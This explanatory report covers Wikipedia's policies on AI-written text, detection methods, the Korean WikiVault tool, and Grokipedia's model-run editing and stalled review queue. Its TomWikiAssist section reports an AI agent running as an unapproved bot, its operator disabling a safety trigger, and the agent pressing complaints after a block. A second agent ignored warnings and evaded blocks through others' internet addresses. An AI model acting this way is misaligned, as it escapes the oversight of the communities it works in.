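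Editors held their first major discussion of chatbots in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release. Existing rules already covered some of the damage, since an invented reference breaks the verifiability policy whoever adds it. Some editors also wanted a dedicated policy, and two comprehensive proposals went to an RfC. Both failed, although editors widely agreed that AI text was a serious threat. Shorter rules were more likely to be adopted. Wikipedia's page on artificial intelligence records the decisions up to August 2025 in this table.

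| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A general policy on language models | Overwhelmingly rejected |
| January 2024 | A second general text, as a policy or guideline | No consensus for any wording |
| December 2024 | Closers and administrators may discount comments that AI obviously wrote | Adopted |
| April 2025 | A ban on most images made wholly by AI | Adopted, with exceptions |
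| July–August 2025 | Speedy deletion of AI-written pages that no person has reviewed | Adopted |
| August 2025 | Treating Markdown formatting as grounds for speedy deletion | Rejected |
| August 2025 | Treating emojis as grounds for speedy deletion | No consensus |
| November 2025 | No new articles written from scratch by AI | Adopted |
| March 2026 | No article text generated or rewritten by AI | Adopted, with exceptions |

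Editors normally discuss a deletion for about a week, and the page stays up in the meantime. Speedy deletion lets an administrator remove it at once. For AI-written pages, the administrator needs a clear sign that the person who posted the text never read it properly, such as a sentence beginning "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or a list of invented references. One editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that people need to be able to delete bogus content as quickly as others can generate it. Editors refused to include Markdown, a way of formatting text that chatbots often use, among the signs because it doesn't consistently indicate that AI wrote a page.

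The November 2025 guideline, as quoted by Willison (2025), was two sentences long and contained one rule, that people should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch. The rule did not cover pasting a chatbot's paragraphs into an existing article. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

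On March 20, 2026, Wikipedia replaced its earlier guideline with one that forbids editors to use a large language model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, but the model must add no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under a separate guideline. Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, published by 404 Media, reports the vote as 40 to 2 and quotes an editor who said that people had been "overwhelmed" by complaints to administrators about AI text.

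The translation exception lets some errors through. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes translators for a group called OKA, who were told to paste an article's opening into Gemini or ChatGPT and use only the suggestions that improved it without changing its meaning. The instructions were sensible, but they relied on each translator to notice when the meaning had changed.

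### The comprehensiveness trap

Writing in *AI & Society* in April 2026, Froneman attributed the early failures to a "comprehensiveness trap". A proposal that tries to anticipate every use of AI raises so many points of disagreement that it cannot reach consensus, even among people who agree on the danger. A deliberately incomplete rule can pass because it addresses a harm that editors have already seen and leaves the harder questions for later.

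Suppose, for example, that a proposal contains ten rules, 90% of editors accept each one, and their objections are unrelated. Only about 35% of editors would accept all ten (0.9 to the tenth power), although any of the rules would pass easily alone. Real objections overlap and people compromise, so the drop would usually be smaller. But an editor who dislikes one clause of a long policy has a reason to oppose the whole text, and different editors dislike different clauses.

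Froneman's history stops in 2025, so the March 2026 guideline is a useful test of the argument. It covers nearly all AI-written article text and still passed almost unanimously, which seems to contradict the argument. But the guideline is only a few paragraphs long, sets no penalties, does not require editors to disclose their use of AI, and leaves translation to another page. Editors therefore had little to disagree about, even though the ban was broad. The 2025 restriction on AI images was also broad and short. The Markdown proposal was very narrow, but it failed because editors didn't think the sign was reliable. The argument holds up better if the trap is the number of disputed points in a proposal rather than the amount of activity it covers.

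Experience probably helped too. In 2023, many editors thought a ban too harsh. By 2026, editors had spent three years removing bad AI text, and Hannah Clover, a prominent editor, told Adair that people had frowned on it for a while and it was good to make this official. This fits another of Froneman's points, that Wikipedia's policies usually codify settled practice instead of anticipating change. The English edition's history can't show whether experience or simpler proposals mattered more, because the proposals became simpler as editors gained experience.

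The German Wikipedia offers a partial comparison. In February 2026, it adopted a comprehensive ban by a majority of almost two-thirds, with exceptions for translation, error detection and research, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. With that level of support, a closer on the English edition might well have found no consensus. The trap may therefore result partly from the English edition's demanding decision rule. A vote allows a long proposal to pass even if a third of the participants object, and they must then follow it.

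Short rules also took time to adopt. More than three years passed between the first big discussion of AI text and a rule against pasting it into existing articles.

### How editors find and remove AI text

Software does some of the initial screening. On English Wikipedia, one filter has logged edits that look AI-generated since December 2025, and another has checked for AI-supplied citations since September 2026. Wikipedia's editing tool also warns people who paste in text that still contains hidden data from a chatbot.

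Volunteer patrollers then review new articles. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group that editors founded in 2023, maintains a guide to the typical signs of AI writing and a noticeboard for suspected cases. The signs include promotional adjectives, odd formatting and references unrelated to the subject. Editors can correct a passage, remove it, or nominate the whole page for deletion.

The slowest step is checking the sources. Suppose someone adds a paragraph saying that asthma in a cement town doubled in ten years, and cites a public health report. The report exists and is about asthma in the town, so the reference looks fine. Only someone who opens the report will discover that the figure isn't in it.

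Wiki Education has found that this kind of error is common. It ran a detector called Pangram on 3,078 new articles by people in its programmes. The detector flagged 178 of them, and most of the cited sentences in those articles failed verification, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. The organisation now also checks new contributions as participants make them, and Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains what happens after a flag:

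1. The participant automatically receives an email.
2. If the text is in a live article, staff remove it.
3. Staff ask the participant to verify each claim by quoting the paragraph of the source that supports it.
4. If the participant can do this, the text is allowed back. If not, staff ask them to keep it out of the article.

This procedure never requires anyone to prove who wrote the text. A student who wrote every word can show that the sources support it, and a student who used a chatbot has to do the checking they skipped. This is much more work than clicking "revert", and most of Wikipedia lacks the paid staff and list of participants that Wiki Education has.

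### How much of Wikipedia is AI-written?

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made the best estimate of the AI-written share of new articles across the site in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They used two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, and set each to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With those settings, the detectors flagged over 5% of roughly 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. The shares for German, French and Italian articles were lower.

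This means the detector would flag at least 50 of every 1,000 new articles. About 10 of those flags would be false, since it wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles. The true number of AI-written articles could still be above 50, because detectors also miss some. Brooks and colleagues present their figures as lower bounds. The estimate also predates the restrictions on article text and two years of model improvements, so today's share could be higher or lower.

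*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the impact of language models on articles at about 1% in certain categories. In Wiki Education's student programme, the share of added content that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025, then fell to just above 10% after the organisation began warning students and following up flags. That figure includes drafts and exercises that never reached an article. The decline is encouraging, but Wiki Education admits it has no good way to tell how much AI text the detector misses, and some students may have learned to disguise theirs.

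### Editors accused by mistake

A detector can estimate the overall share of AI text well and still be unfair to individual writers. Pew Research Center, which has used the detector Pangram on large collections of web pages, uses it to track that share over time, not to decide who wrote a particular page.

People also make mistakes when judging whether AI wrote a text. Research has found that heavy users of language models can tell whether AI wrote an article about 90% of the time, while people who rarely use them do only slightly better than chance. If a heavy user reviews 1,000 new articles, 50 of them written by AI, and judges 90% of each kind correctly, they will catch 45 of the AI articles but also wrongly flag 95 of the 950 written by people. About two-thirds of the articles they flag will therefore be human-written. A patroller who only examines pages with other warning signs will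 make a smaller share of false accusations, because AI wrote a larger share of those pages.

Because some people write like language models, the March 2026 guideline requires more than stylistic evidence to justify sanctions. It advises editors to consider whether the text follows the content policies and to look at the person's recent edits. Checking recent edits helps veterans more than newcomers, who have few to show. Even before the ban, Zhou and colleagues found that other editors responded well to AI-assisted work from experienced people but tended to reject it from newcomers.

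Long experience does not always help either. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years on Wikipedia describes a false accusation about an article they had mostly written. They complained to the Arbitration Committee, which dismissed the complaint, and to the Wikimedia Foundation, which they say rejected it without explanation. This is one side of an unfinished dispute, but it points to a real gap. The new rules are useful because they work quickly, which also gives the accused less time to answer.

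AI text can be correctly detected but attributed to the wrong editor. Some of the flags on students' work came from AI text that was already in the article when the student began editing. Editors can settle such cases by checking the page's history to see who added the text.

### The agent that filed a complaint

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist was writing and editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. A patroller became suspicious, which led to a case that editors had not anticipated when they wrote Wikipedia's rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts the case.

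Patrollers flagged an account's writing as AI-generated on March 6. The account replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without constant instructions. It also posted a notice on its user page saying it took responsibility for checking its sources. One editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped. Another editor blocked the account indefinitely.

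Editors blocked the agent for running as an unapproved bot, as Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) confirms. Bots have needed approval and a human supervisor since 2002. Several news stories connected the block with the ban on AI text, but the ban came about two weeks later. At the time of the block, the guideline of November 2025 already discouraged new articles written by AI. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline banning AI text, told Adair that it responded to AI agents as well as people, because an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

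Blocked accounts can usually still post on their own talk page. Less than a week after the block, the editor who had imposed it used that page to ask what the agent was for. The agent answered at length and gave a name for its operator. Someone posted the string of characters again, but it had no effect, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then posted a complaint under the heading "Conduct concerns". It accused an editor of using a slur against it ("clanker"), described the string as harassment and objected to questions about its operator's identity. Since it could not use the administrators' noticeboard, it asked any uninvolved editor to take the complaint there. Editors responded by removing its access to the talk page.

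The agent may have acted less independently than this suggests. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, told 404 Media that he had set it to work on Wikipedia because important material was missing, and that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience on its blog. According to the blog, the agent chose its own articles and edited them without his approval. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent as writing that editors had questioned "whether I was real enough to have made those choices".

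The complaint raised the question of standing, meaning who is entitled to bring a case. One argument for considering it on its merits is that the comments were public, so an uninvolved editor could check whether they were abusive, whoever reported them. But the rules on civility exist to protect people and keep volunteers from leaving, and neither purpose clearly applies to software. An agent can also keep citing policy almost without limit, so if volunteers had to answer every agent's complaints, a few agents could take up most of the time volunteers spend on a noticeboard. The editors never had to settle the question, because removing talk page access ended the conversation.

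Accountability was a harder problem. The agent promised to take responsibility, but this meant little because it had no reputation to protect and no reason to fear a ban. Only its operator could meaningfully be responsible. Yet Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's identity, and nobody on the site could be sure the name the agent gave was real. The bot approval requirement solves this by identifying a responsible person in advance, but only if people apply. One editor also pointed out that the community would have to treat an agent and a person pretending to be one in the same way.

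Editors had been discussing agents since mid-February, before the case, in a thread that grew to more than 140 comments. Some thought the rule against bot-like editing was enough. Others replied that this rule was designed for fast, high-volume edits, and an agent can work at a human pace. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through other people's home internet addresses. They blocked that one as well. Both were fairly easy to catch, and these cases cannot show how many less conspicuous agents have gone unnoticed.

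### A tool that editors halted and one they kept

Wikipedia's editors accept some uses of AI, but they have objected strongly when someone else decides how to use it. In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation announced a two-week trial of machine-written summaries at the top of articles on mobile devices. Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation* notes that only readers who opted in would have seen them. Editors still protested, one calling it a "ghastly idea", and the Foundation halted the trial within days. Editors have often argued most over an article's opening, as they did for half a year over the opening of the Jerusalem article. A machine summary above it could have undone their compromise without anyone editing the article.

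The Korean Wikipedia had adopted a language model tool, WikiVault, only a month earlier. A Korean editor built it with funding from the local association Wikimedia Korea, and it mainly translates articles from the English edition. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with ten of the tool's users and an analysis of the Korean edition's records.

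WikiVault addressed a shortage of contributors that Korean editors already recognised. One editor estimated that the Korean edition had about 10% as many articles as the English one but only 2.5% as many active contributors. The tool converts sentences, links, references and formatting, and the editor then revises the result. In less than ten months, its 55 users created 7,607 articles with it, which was 11.1% of the edition's new articles. WikiVault accounted for 27.0% of all added text. Nearly 80% of its users had made more than 1,000 edits before they tried it.

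The people behind WikiVault released their AI tool without first seeking broad agreement and planned to withdraw it if the response was bad. One participant explained that announcing it before anybody could try it would have started a long, unproductive argument. The Foundation told editors about its summaries in advance, so prior consultation can't explain why WikiVault survived and the summaries didn't.

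Song and colleagues credit three conditions. The tool had legitimacy because it came from within the community. Its makers limited its reach by requiring editors to switch it on in their settings. Its use was visible because the software tagged every edit made with it. Users also saw a notice that they were responsible for reviewing the translation, so each article had someone who could answer for it.

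The tags soon revealed a backlog of unreviewed translations. Some users published immediately and planned to check their translations later, and one participant counted 3,366 articles still waiting. Newly created WikiVault articles were also 13.6 percentage points more likely than comparable articles to have text removed in their first week. Editors formed a team to work through the backlog, but new translations kept arriving. On February 23, 2026, after a public discussion, the community introduced a daily limit for each user. One supporter had feared that without a limit, others would demand a complete ban.

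This resembles the gradual rule-making that Froneman recommends, but Korean editors began by permitting the tool, while English-edition editors mostly added prohibitions. The Korean approach was easier to adjust because editors could count the tagged articles instead of guessing which ones AI had helped to write. It also depended on honest and mostly experienced users, since editors can't use the tags to identify someone who pastes in text from an ordinary chatbot.

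The study has gaps. One of the ten interviewees later became a co-author, the interviews left out editors who avoided WikiVault, and the researchers did not check the translations for accuracy. They did find that translations affected neutrality in a less obvious way, by bringing over the English edition's choices about what to include and how to describe it. One administrator noticed more editors treating those choices as correct. For example, the English edition may call an athlete "one of the world's best" if a source supports it, but this administrator considered such praise a breach of the Korean edition's neutrality rule. Korean editors responded by holding events to write about local subjects from local sources, and WikiVault was of little use for this work.

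## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written and reviewed by one model

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, while Wikipedia's editors were writing rules to keep AI text out of their articles. An AI model makes the final decision on every sentence in Grokipedia. The encyclopedia opened with about 885,000 English articles, and by August 2026 its home page listed more than 6 million, not far short of the English Wikipedia's total.

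Musk presented Grokipedia as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers too liberal, but much of its text came from Wikipedia. Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Musk said programmers had told Grok, his company's language model, to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Wikipedia's licence allows this reuse. At launch, articles that Grok had copied unchanged carried a notice crediting Wikipedia.

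### How readers suggest changes

A reader who finds a mistake highlights the passage and fills in a form with the change they want. Grok approves or rejects the suggestion and gives its reasons. Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions. In the first few months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes.

Suppose Grokipedia's article on the cement town states that the works caused the increase in asthma. On Wikipedia, a reader who had the public health report could delete the sentence, and anyone who wanted it back would have to argue for it. On Grokipedia, the reader can only suggest a change, and the sentence stays up while Grok reviews it. If Grok rejects the suggestion, the reader can reword it and try again, but can't delete the sentence, appeal to another reviewer or ask uninvolved people to judge. *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting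 Wikipedia's future* (Gildersleve, 2025) calls the site a "walled garden" that lacks many of Wikipedia's interactive functions.

Readers did want to argue about contested topics. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) collected the 13,116 changes to Grokipedia that 4,506 people proposed in the first four weeks. Among pages people were editing on both sites, Wikipedia's editors concentrated on people in the news, such as politicians who had just taken office, while Grokipedia's contributors focused more on Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, COVID-19 and climate change.

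### Grok reviews its own suggestions

Grok also suggests changes to articles, then decides whether to accept them. Its suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and came to make up more than three-quarters of all suggestions, according to an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism reported in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Many seemed to come from trending topics or daily news on X. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

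Grok doesn't approve every edit it proposes. After the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with a Fox News host, Grok suggested adding the refusal to her article. It then rejected the addition on the grounds that a minor personal conflict would distract from more notable events. A Wikipedia editor might have made the same argument under the site's policy on due weight.

But acceptance rates don't show whether the decisions were right. On January 31, 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. Files released the day before mentioned him several times. A second review by the same model is a weak safeguard, since copies of a model tend to miss the same errors. To test the reviews properly, people would have to check a random sample of Grok's decisions against the sources.

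### Five months without a decision

Grokipedia stopped ruling on suggested edits after April 24, 2026, and did not tell its readers. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed that some suggestions had been pending for more than six weeks. To test whether Grok was just avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested adding that SpaceX had gone public. Other readers had already suggested this, some of them the day after the June 12 offering, and their suggestions were also still pending.

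DiResta and Robertson then used Grokipedia's search box to find its most viewed pages. They examined 34,519 pages that had at least one suggested change, with a total of 225,496 suggestions, and found no decisions from the previous three months. The freeze affected leading politicians of both American parties and a second-division football club, so the subject matter cannot explain it. A surge of spam is also an unlikely explanation, because 97% of the suggestions were labeled as factual updates, and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those. Grok did not seem to be changing articles in other ways either. About 480 pages had archived copies from both before and after April 24, and their text had not changed.

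Grok's automated accounts had made 57.8% of all suggestions, but they stopped in stages between March and mid-April. People continued to send about 216 a week. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. Only about 3,000 would have arrived after the freeze at that weekly rate, so most of the backlog was probably older, unless the two figures cover different pages. If most of it was older, Grok had been leaving many suggestions unanswered even while it decided the typical one in minutes.

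The freeze wasted a lot of work by a few people. Thirteen contributors had made 42.6% of all human suggestions, and the busiest had sent more than 8,000. One frequent contributor wrote on X that someone they identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but could not give a status update.

The record of past decisions had also become unreliable. The software linked each suggestion to the passage the reader had highlighted. On March 14, Grok apparently rewrote much of the encyclopedia, which seems to have broken many of these links. The log then showed many accepted suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". For example, Grok had accepted ten early suggestions about the actress Prunella Scales. Nine later appeared as rejected, although their contents seemed to be in the article. DiResta and Robertson discovered this because the Tow Center had saved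 the earlier decisions from a public feed, which had stopped working by early March.

Outdated Grokipedia articles can also mislead people who never visit the site, because AI systems cite them. DiResta and Robertson refer to an analysis that found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia across AI systems, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million to Wikipedia.

Grokipedia started updating again in late September 2026, about five months after it stopped. Version 0.3 followed, with a new logo and a redesigned page for live edits, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The redesigned page should make new decisions easier to follow. But in November Adair described the stoppage as mysterious, and it is unclear what happened to the pending suggestions.

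### Which articles Grok rewrote

Grokipedia started from copies of Wikipedia articles, so researchers can compare the articles that Grok left unchanged with those it changed. Hadad and colleagues downloaded 874,955 Grokipedia pages within a week of the launch. They counted a page as rewritten if it lacked the notice crediting Wikipedia, then looked for features of the original articles that predicted rewriting.

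The launch version mostly covered popular subjects. With other features held constant, a Wikipedia article in the lowest of four bands for page views had a 0.5% chance of being in Grokipedia, compared with 83% for one in the highest band. Among the articles included, Grok was more likely to rewrite those with many references, recent edits and recent reverts, and less likely to rewrite the most viewed ones. It therefore tended to replace text that Wikipedia's editors were still disputing. The measure is crude, though, because it counts any page without the notice as rewritten, however little Grok changed.

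Rewriting usually left the main story intact. Hadad and colleagues took 395 widely read articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and used software to extract who did what to whom. For instance, the software would record a supportive link from Senator Mark Kelly to Donald Trump if a sentence said that Kelly credited Trump with helping to secure a deal. More than three-quarters of the people and organisations they compared were portrayed similarly in both encyclopedias.

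The openings differed more for a few political figures. A language model labelled sentences that expressed praise or emphasised conflict in the openings of 374 of these articles. The scores for the two encyclopedias were moderately correlated, with coefficients between 0.41 and 0.65 depending on the subject and the measure. But Grokipedia was more flattering about Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and Marjorie Taylor Greene, and emphasised the controversies around them less. It also praised the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones more than Wikipedia did.

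These results may understate the differences, because the test of praise and conflict covered only the openings of articles. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) reports that Eibl and colleagues found the two encyclopedias diverge more in later sections, especially on controversial topics.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues also summarise Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), who compared 17,790 pairs of articles on the same subjects. About a third of the Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, and Grok had substantially rewritten the rest. The rewritten articles were longer and had fewer references per word. In subjects such as religion, history, literature and art, they cited news outlets further to the right. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that over half of all entries were close copies, but for a different set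 of articles.

### Where the references lead

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared the launch version of Grokipedia with Wikipedia and checked Grokipedia's sources against the ratings that Wikipedia's editors maintain. About 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, were to sources that those editors had deprecated or rated generally unreliable. Such sources were especially common on controversial subjects, where 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one generally unreliable source, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. For blacklisted sources, the figures were nearly 22% and 2%.

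Grokipedia cites more blacklisted sources than Wikipedia partly because Wikipedia's software blocks links to them. The comparison also uses source ratings that Musk's supporters think are biased. Still, some of Grokipedia's sources, including the neo-Nazi forum mentioned in the title of Indicator's report, would be poor choices by almost any standard. DiResta found that Grokipedia left it unclear whether vaccines cause autism and relied on discredited authors with retracted work.

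Mehdizadeh and colleagues avoided the argument over ratings by sorting citations by who produced the source rather than by its quality. The October 2026 version of their study used articles collected in September, so it covers a much later Grokipedia than the other comparisons do. They compared 1,000 of the most heavily revised Wikipedia articles with the matching Grokipedia articles, using a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types.

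| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per article | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| Average citations per article | 337 | 257 |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| News and journalism | 43.5% of citations | 30.9% of citations |
| Academic work | 26.6% of citations | About 10% of citations |

Grokipedia instead relied more on company publications, government documents, opinion pieces and reference works. The largest relative differences were in user-generated material such as posts and personal blogs, which had 4.9 times the share of citations it had in Wikipedia, and in material from think tanks and campaign groups, which had 2.7 times the share. Academic work made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations in all four broad subject areas. In history and society, it made up 14% of citations in the average Grokipedia article, compared with 36% in the average Wikipedia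 article.

Wikipedia and Grokipedia differed most on subjects such as the Holocaust, the American Revolutionary War and George Washington. They were almost identical on Switzerland, tropical cyclones and the iPod. When a second language model classified a sample of the citations, it agreed with the first on 82% of them. People also had trouble classifying the citations on which the models disagreed, so the boundary between news and opinion is uncertain. But classification errors are unlikely to explain the gap in academic sources.

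Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic and government websites among the 100 sites that Grokipedia cited most. Both this finding and the later study's can be true, because counting websites misses many scholarly books. About 10% of the Wikipedia citations in the later study linked to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and others had no link. Grokipedia had also changed between the two studies.

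The number of references in a Grokipedia article also depended more closely on its length, rising by about 21 for each extra 1,000 words. Wikipedia articles of similar length differed much more in how many references they had. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that Wikipedia's editors add references where somebody has challenged a claim, so disputed paragraphs may collect more of them than uncontroversial ones.

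### Errors in the new text

A change of sources matters less if the resulting text is accurate. Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's articles about himself. One merged him with a baseball player of the same name, who died in 2002, and credited him with 19 years in the minor leagues. He found 32 errors in the other, a 5,600-word biography labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have invented. Wikipedia's article about him had about 700 words and no errors.

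This is one person's check of two articles, but few people could have done it as thoroughly. PolitiFact had earlier found that where Grokipedia departed from Wikipedia, its text lacked references, cited sources that didn't support it, or contained misleading or opinionated claims. Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, reviewed the first version more sympathetically. He found the writing acceptable, if rather turgid, and traced several errors to bad sources that a careful person might have questioned. He had hoped for an end to Wikipedia's source blacklists, but his review shows that somebody still has to judge the sources.

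### What a single author loses

When Grok rewrites a disputed article, readers can no longer see the dispute. Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) objects that Grokipedia blurs established knowledge into "one opaque voice". Grokipedia's log shows suggestions and Grok's replies, which is more than most chatbots offer, but it doesn't bring readers who disagree into a discussion where they would have to answer each other. 404 Media's *Grokipedia Is the Antithesis of Everything That Makes Wikipedia Good* defends even Wikipedia's odder disputes, such as one over which deaths count as unusual. Readers can see from that dispute that the category is a matter of judgement, whatever the editors decide.

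Semafor's *Elon Musk launches ‘anti-woke’ online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025) compared the openings of Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on George Floyd, whose murder by a police officer in 2020 led to worldwide protests. Wikipedia's opening focused on the murder and the protests, while Grokipedia's focused on his criminal record and destructive riots. A reader who dislikes Grokipedia's version can't revert it, as they could on Wikipedia, and can only ask the model that wrote it to change the wording.

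Unlike the closer of an RfC, Grok judges complaints about its own writing, and readers have nowhere else to take them. The site also depends on Grok for every correction, so when Grok stopped working on Grokipedia, nobody else could fix an article and thousands of suggestions went unanswered. On Wikipedia, people could still remove vandalism when the main anti-vandalism bot broke down.

Finally, Grokipedia lacks a stable record like Wikipedia's page histories, because some of the decisions in its log later changed without explanation. A reader who used the site's record to check how the article on Prunella Scales had developed would have got the wrong answer.

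### Musk's aims, the sources and the site's age

Grokipedia's text might differ from Wikipedia's even if both had talk pages and reverts. Musk wanted an encyclopedia to correct what he saw as left-wing bias, and a volunteer community with that aim might also have written a flattering article about Trump. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". CJR cites a *New York Times* analysis that found Musk had previously manipulated particular answers from Grok, though it is unclear how much he can affect Grokipedia's decisions. The Croatian Wikipedia shows that people can also slant an encyclopedia that has the usual tools for disagreement.

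The choice of sources is another possible explanation. If SpaceXAI told Grok to follow Wikipedia's source ratings, many of the worst citations would probably disappear even if no human opponent objected to them. If Wikipedia's editors stopped using the ratings, their articles might become more like Grokipedia's.

Grokipedia is also young, and Wikipedia's editors took years to settle on their current treatment of homeopathy. Some of Grokipedia's errors may disappear as its models improve. The studies of the launch version are somewhat out of date, although the differences in sources that Mehdizadeh and colleagues found remained almost a year later.

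A fourth complication is that Grok began with text that Wikipedia's editors had argued over for years. When the two encyclopedias agree, Grokipedia may be benefiting from those arguments, which makes Grok look better than it is. A model that had to write without Wikipedia might do much worse on contested topics.

The Grokipedia studies can't show how much of the slant or inaccuracy comes from the lack of human opponents, because none of them compares articles written with and without opposition. To do that, researchers would need one model to write two sets of articles with the same instructions and sources. People with opposing views could revert and discuss edits to one set, while the model alone reviewed the other. After several months, independent experts could compare the two sets without knowing which was which.

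The evidence about control is stronger because it doesn't require comparing the text. Readers could not undo a change, had no other reviewer to turn to and waited months for decisions. A better-run company could process the queue promptly and keep the log accurate, but readers would still have no veto or outside review unless the company chose to provide them.

### The case for AI reference works

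Grokipedia reached millions of articles in less than a year, much faster than Wikipedia's volunteers did. Many of those articles began as copies, and millions of minor pages have had no visits, so the total overstates the achievement. But a model can return to obscure pages that no volunteer is watching, where Wikipedia's methods are weakest.

Most suggestions to Grokipedia were simple updates, which a Wikipedia editor could usually make instantly. Comparing a three-minute decision with an RfC, which usually takes weeks, therefore overstates Grokipedia's speed advantage. Its real advantage was that a stranger could quickly get a reasoned reply, which newcomers often don't get when their work is reverted on Wikipedia.

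Adair gave the writing a D but still thinks Wikipedia's editors can learn from it. His Wikipedia biography was accurate, but it included trivial events, gave too little attention to larger ones and contained no criticism of his work. He found that Grok was good at locating details in obscure parts of the internet and could add balance to articles that needed it. DiResta and Robertson also found many thorough, well-structured articles on Grokipedia. They think an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover events and people more broadly and deeply, particularly if people helped review it.

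Grokipedia may already have prompted people to improve Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf, whose study Mehdizadeh and colleagues summarise, used the launch as a natural experiment on 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. Biographies with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more page views and human edits. Editing rose most where the two articles differed most, perhaps because Grokipedia's version gave Wikipedia's editors new material to add or a different account to argue against.

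## Putting a model's answers under public dispute

Grokipedia's readers had to take every complaint to the model that had written the text. Researchers have tested ways to give people more control. In some projects, a community decided what counted as a right answer from an AI system. In others, people wrote rules together, or an AI drafted a statement that a divided group could accept. None of these let the public correct a chatbot's answers, but they tested several steps that such a process would need.

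### Editors who set the test for an AI system

Wikipedia uses AI to flag edits that may damage articles, and somebody has to decide which flags are right. An older system, Wikilabels, had one volunteer label each edit on a separate website. Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues (2024) built Wikibench, a tool that let editors label edits during their normal patrols and argue about the labels on talk pages.

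Each editor recorded whether an edit damaged the article and whether the person who made it meant well, and could mark the judgement as uncertain. Each edit also had a shared label, which started as the first editor's judgement and which anyone could change. Editors had to settle this label by discussion because the software did not set it by majority. The individual labels stayed visible beside it. Disagreement between unsure editors probably meant that the edit was ambiguous, while disagreement between confident editors probably meant that they had different standards.

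Twelve editors labelled 757 edits in the week-long main study. To check the results, the researchers took 33 edits on which Wikibench and Wikilabels differed and asked five other editors to label them again through ordinary discussion. These five editors' conclusions tended to match Wikibench's.

The new labels reversed the ranking of two models. The Wikimedia Foundation had developed Revert-Risk to replace an older model, ORES, and its developers' tests on past reverts favoured Revert-Risk. On the editors' labels, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Revert-Risk had learned from past reverts, which editors make for many reasons. For example, it flagged an edit that was fighting vandalism and that the vandal had reverted.

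The editors also changed the exercise. After an argument over whether too many links damage an article, they rewrote the researchers' definition of "damaging". They excluded edits that only administrators could still see, and added a notice restricting use of the data because damaging edits were overrepresented. The editors were a small group of volunteers, and one worried that less experienced editors might copy the labels of prominent ones. But their changes show that people who know a subject can improve an exercise like this as well as take part in it.

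Dutch editors had a harder problem because they had no agreed standard for a model to follow. They had labels for the best and worst articles but had been discussing the grades in between since 2004 without settling them. In *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream*, Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues (2025) describe how building a model helped the editors write the standard.

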